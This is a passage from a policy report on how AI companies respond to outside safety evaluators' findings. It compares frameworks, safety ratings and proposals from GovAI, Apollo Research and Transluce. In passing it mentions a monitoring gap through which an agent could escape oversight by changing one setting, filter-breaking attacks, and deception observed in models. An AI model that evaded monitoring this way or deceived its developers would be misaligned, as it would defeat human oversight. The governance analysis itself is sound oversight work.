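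Triggers that a company judges for itself come next, because a company that never invites an evaluator has no findings to respond to. They do less harm once a model is on sale, because outsiders can then test it without an invitation. They matter a great deal for unreleased models and those kept for internal use. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how long a dispute over a trigger can last when the company itself decides whether the trigger has been met.

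Recording whether a finding has been resolved would take little extra work. Suppose the company told the laboratory on 20 February that it had repaired the filters. The laboratory could then repeat the attack 200 times, with much less effort than it took to discover it. Without a retest, nobody outside the company would know whether the repair worked, and the company might not know either.

Deadlines matter most when a decision is hard to reverse. If a company published a model's weights on 1 March, an answer on 2 March would be too late.

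Unstated weight is the least serious of the five and may even be desirable. Suppose a framework barred any release after an outside laboratory broke the filters in more than 20% of attempts. The company would then have a strong reason to hire a laboratory with weak attacks. A 19% failure rate against an easy attack could also be more worrying than 30% against one that only experts could carry out. Someone has to weigh the evidence case by case, and the objection is that companies can do so without showing anyone how.

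### What the ratings measure

The best-known ratings, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), assess companies' safety practices in general. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise, and each decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades for an overall score.

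Two domains bear on outside findings. "Risk Assessment" includes testing by outsiders and independent review of a company's own tests, while "Safety Frameworks" covers the published policies. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon. It gave the other five companies these grades:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Overall score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.66 |
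| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 1.32 |
| xAI | D- | D | 0.65 |

The order roughly matches the comparison of texts, with Anthropic first and xAI last. Reviewers credited Anthropic for its external reviews of Risk Reports and its yearly check on procedure. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they wanted Google DeepMind to add an independent audit and an executive risk officer.

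Some of the grades apply to older versions of the companies' frameworks. xAI replaced its framework on 30 June, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, so its D grade doesn't reflect the removal of the section on third-party review. Anthropic's current version took effect on 8 July, but the changes were much smaller.

The reviewers also found that almost no company gets genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, saying the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Findings from such testing could still affect the public release, but they would come too late to prevent any earlier harm inside the company.

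None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators specifically measures what a company did with an evaluator's findings. One covers how companies respond to major safety incidents, but those involve serious actual or potential harm from their products. A company could therefore earn credit for inviting evaluations from several respected laboratories even if it ignored everything they reported. The institute's company survey already asks about evaluators' financial ties, and the institute could close this gap by adding a question about how companies responded to the findings.

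METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks does not score how firmly each company has committed itself.

### The case for loose wording

Companies have real reasons to avoid firm commitments on outside findings. Few organisations can do the evaluations, and requiring an outside review before every release could delay useful models or push companies towards poorly qualified reviewers. Charnock and colleagues favour much more outside scrutiny, but they acknowledge that there are few experts and think excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical.

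Outside results can also be wrong. METR halved one of its estimates of GPT-5.4's abilities after people checked how the model had succeeded. If a framework had required OpenAI to act on the first figure, it would have acted on an error. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal work, for use "where appropriate". On this view, the developer should make the final judgement because it knows the model best and bears responsibility for the consequences. If evaluators could block a release, a company might also blame them when a model they had approved caused harm.

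A detailed public reply about a broken filter could also help the next attacker. Sharing documents such as incident reports carries a legal risk, as Charnock and colleagues point out, because the documents may then become subject to compelled disclosure. A company that expects to be sued may not want to put in writing that it knew about a weakness and accepted it.

Tougher terms might also reduce outside access, most of which is still voluntary. A company that must answer every criticism in public may admit fewer evaluators. Informal arrangements can work well in the meantime. In March 2026, while testing Anthropic's agent monitoring, METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, apparently without any formal rule requiring it to.

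Binding rules can fail as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company that passed such an audit could use it as evidence of responsibility without changing its practices.

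### The case against it

Most of these arguments support letting the company decide what to do about a finding, but they give it much less reason to keep that decision from the evaluator. If a result is wrong, the company can explain the error, which would help the evaluator design a better test. A reply under a confidentiality agreement would not help attackers, and the company could publish a shorter version after fixing the problem.

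Evaluators have already published specific weaknesses. METR reported that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An agent could escape monitoring entirely if someone changed a single setting. Readers could understand the problem from that description without seeing Anthropic's code.

The shortage of evaluators is a better argument against requiring external testing than against requiring companies to reply to findings. The EU code's testing rule already has an exception for this shortage. A duty to reply needs no such exception, because it applies only after an evaluator has delivered a finding.

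Legal risk is a stronger objection, because a written reply might well help someone suing the company, and lawyers will advise against creating one. But the evaluator's report already shows that the company knew of the problem. A reasoned reply could help the company's defence by showing that it took the finding seriously, whereas silence might look like negligence.

Leaving the choice to companies also distorts which findings exist. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be more willing to commission one-off assessments when they expect good results, and that merely announcing a review could give the public a false sense of security. If companies invite evaluators when they are confident, and publicise the invitation but not their response to the findings, the public record will make their models look better than they are.

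Loose wording also makes it harder to notice when a company changes course. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the policy's "fundamental design principle" and argues that by adopting it, Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Critics could make that accusation because the earlier policy had promised something definite, and they would have had a much weaker case against a company that had promised to pause "where appropriate".

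The best argument for flexibility is therefore that companies need to use their judgement, and they could still do so if they had to give reasons. Companies might respond to such a duty by inviting fewer evaluators, which remains a serious concern as long as access is voluntary. This suggests introducing the duty to reply together with a trigger that companies do not control, so that they cannot avoid replying by keeping evaluators out.

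### GovAI's proposal

Charnock and colleagues' paper comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, and appeared on 21 September 2026. It is mainly about embedded evaluators, but its terms for handling findings would suit other kinds of outside assessment as well. It asks four things of a company that receives a finding:

- A designated senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings and is formally accountable for the company's response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one example.
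- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
- The company publishes a response that says which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and timeline, and why it has declined any others.
- It then publishes periodic updates on its progress.

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, including any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. They would keep editorial control, and companies could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information. Because the evaluators would work inside the company continuously, they could check whether fixes still worked after other systems had changed.

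In the hypothetical case, the laboratory's finding would go to the designated employee. If the company released the model without fixing the filters and the laboratory considered this dangerous, the matter would go to the board. The company would have to explain publicly why it had rejected the recommendation, or give a date for fixing the filters. If it did neither, the evaluators' next quarterly report would list the weakness as unresolved.

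The proposal sets no deadline for the company's response, so a model could be on sale for weeks before the company explained itself. Charnock and colleagues also don't specify how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board, and an evaluator and a company could easily disagree about that. They don't specify how much weight a finding should carry either, but that omission is sensible for the reasons above.

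They would eventually like particularly serious concerns to go to a government body if the board fails to deal with them. Unlike an evaluator, a regulator might be able to order a repair. But they concede this may be difficult to arrange while companies can still refuse to take part. In the meantime, they want agreements to protect individual evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities.

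### Apollo's proposals

In its September 2026 principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research stresses that findings need to influence real decisions. To follow this principle, a company would have to deliver findings to decision-makers before they decide.

In a separate proposal, Apollo Research argues that outsiders should routinely assess how a company trained a model, as well as test the finished version. The assessors could examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and "the process by which the developer responded to warning signs". For example, if a company had seen signs of deception halfway through training, an assessor could ask who knew, what they changed and whether they checked that the change worked.

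Under this proposal, the company would keep a usable record of its decisions and let outsiders read it. The proposal mostly concerns warning signs during training, many of which the company would notice itself. But the record could also cover outside findings, and whoever assessed the next model could start with the previous assessor's objections. The record would not entitle evaluators to a reply, though it would make forgotten findings easier to discover.

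### AEF-1 and the evaluator's own clock

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. The requirement doesn't oblige a company to respond, but it can put pressure on the company by giving the evaluator a settled plan for going public.

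Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which took effect in August 2026, Transluce generally tells the developer about a serious security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the model is publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after notifying the developer before it discloses the vulnerability publicly. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

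If Transluce had found the attack on the biology filters and counted the 60 days from 8 February, it could have published by 9 April. That is later than the planned launch, so the policy would not guarantee a fix before release, but it would at least prevent the company from keeping the problem secret indefinitely.

The 60-day limit covers only the most serious and widely recognised weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce treats deception and most other troubling behaviour as "behavioral flaws", and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. The limit would therefore not apply to a finding like Apollo's about Claude Opus 4. Transluce makes this distinction because a developer may have no quick fix for a deceptive model, and the public may benefit from knowing about it sooner.

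A contract can also override the policy. Transluce says a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following its usual practice when it has privileged access to a company's systems, though it will try to respect the policy's spirit. This exception matters most for unreleased models, which outsiders can usually test only under contract. A company that wanted to support the standard could accept the evaluator's disclosure policy in the contract.

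Companies also have a practical reason to treat evaluators well. Transluce may publish findings without first warning a developer that has repeatedly retaliated against evaluators, or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy protecting good-faith researchers from legal action. Such a developer could learn about a broken filter only when the public does.

The policy also helps check repairs. Transluce gives developers examples they can reproduce, but it may hold back some of its attacks' exact wording. If a company only blocked the examples it received, the withheld attacks would still succeed. In the invented case, the laboratory could give the company 150 of its 200 attempts and keep the other 50 for a retest before 1 March.
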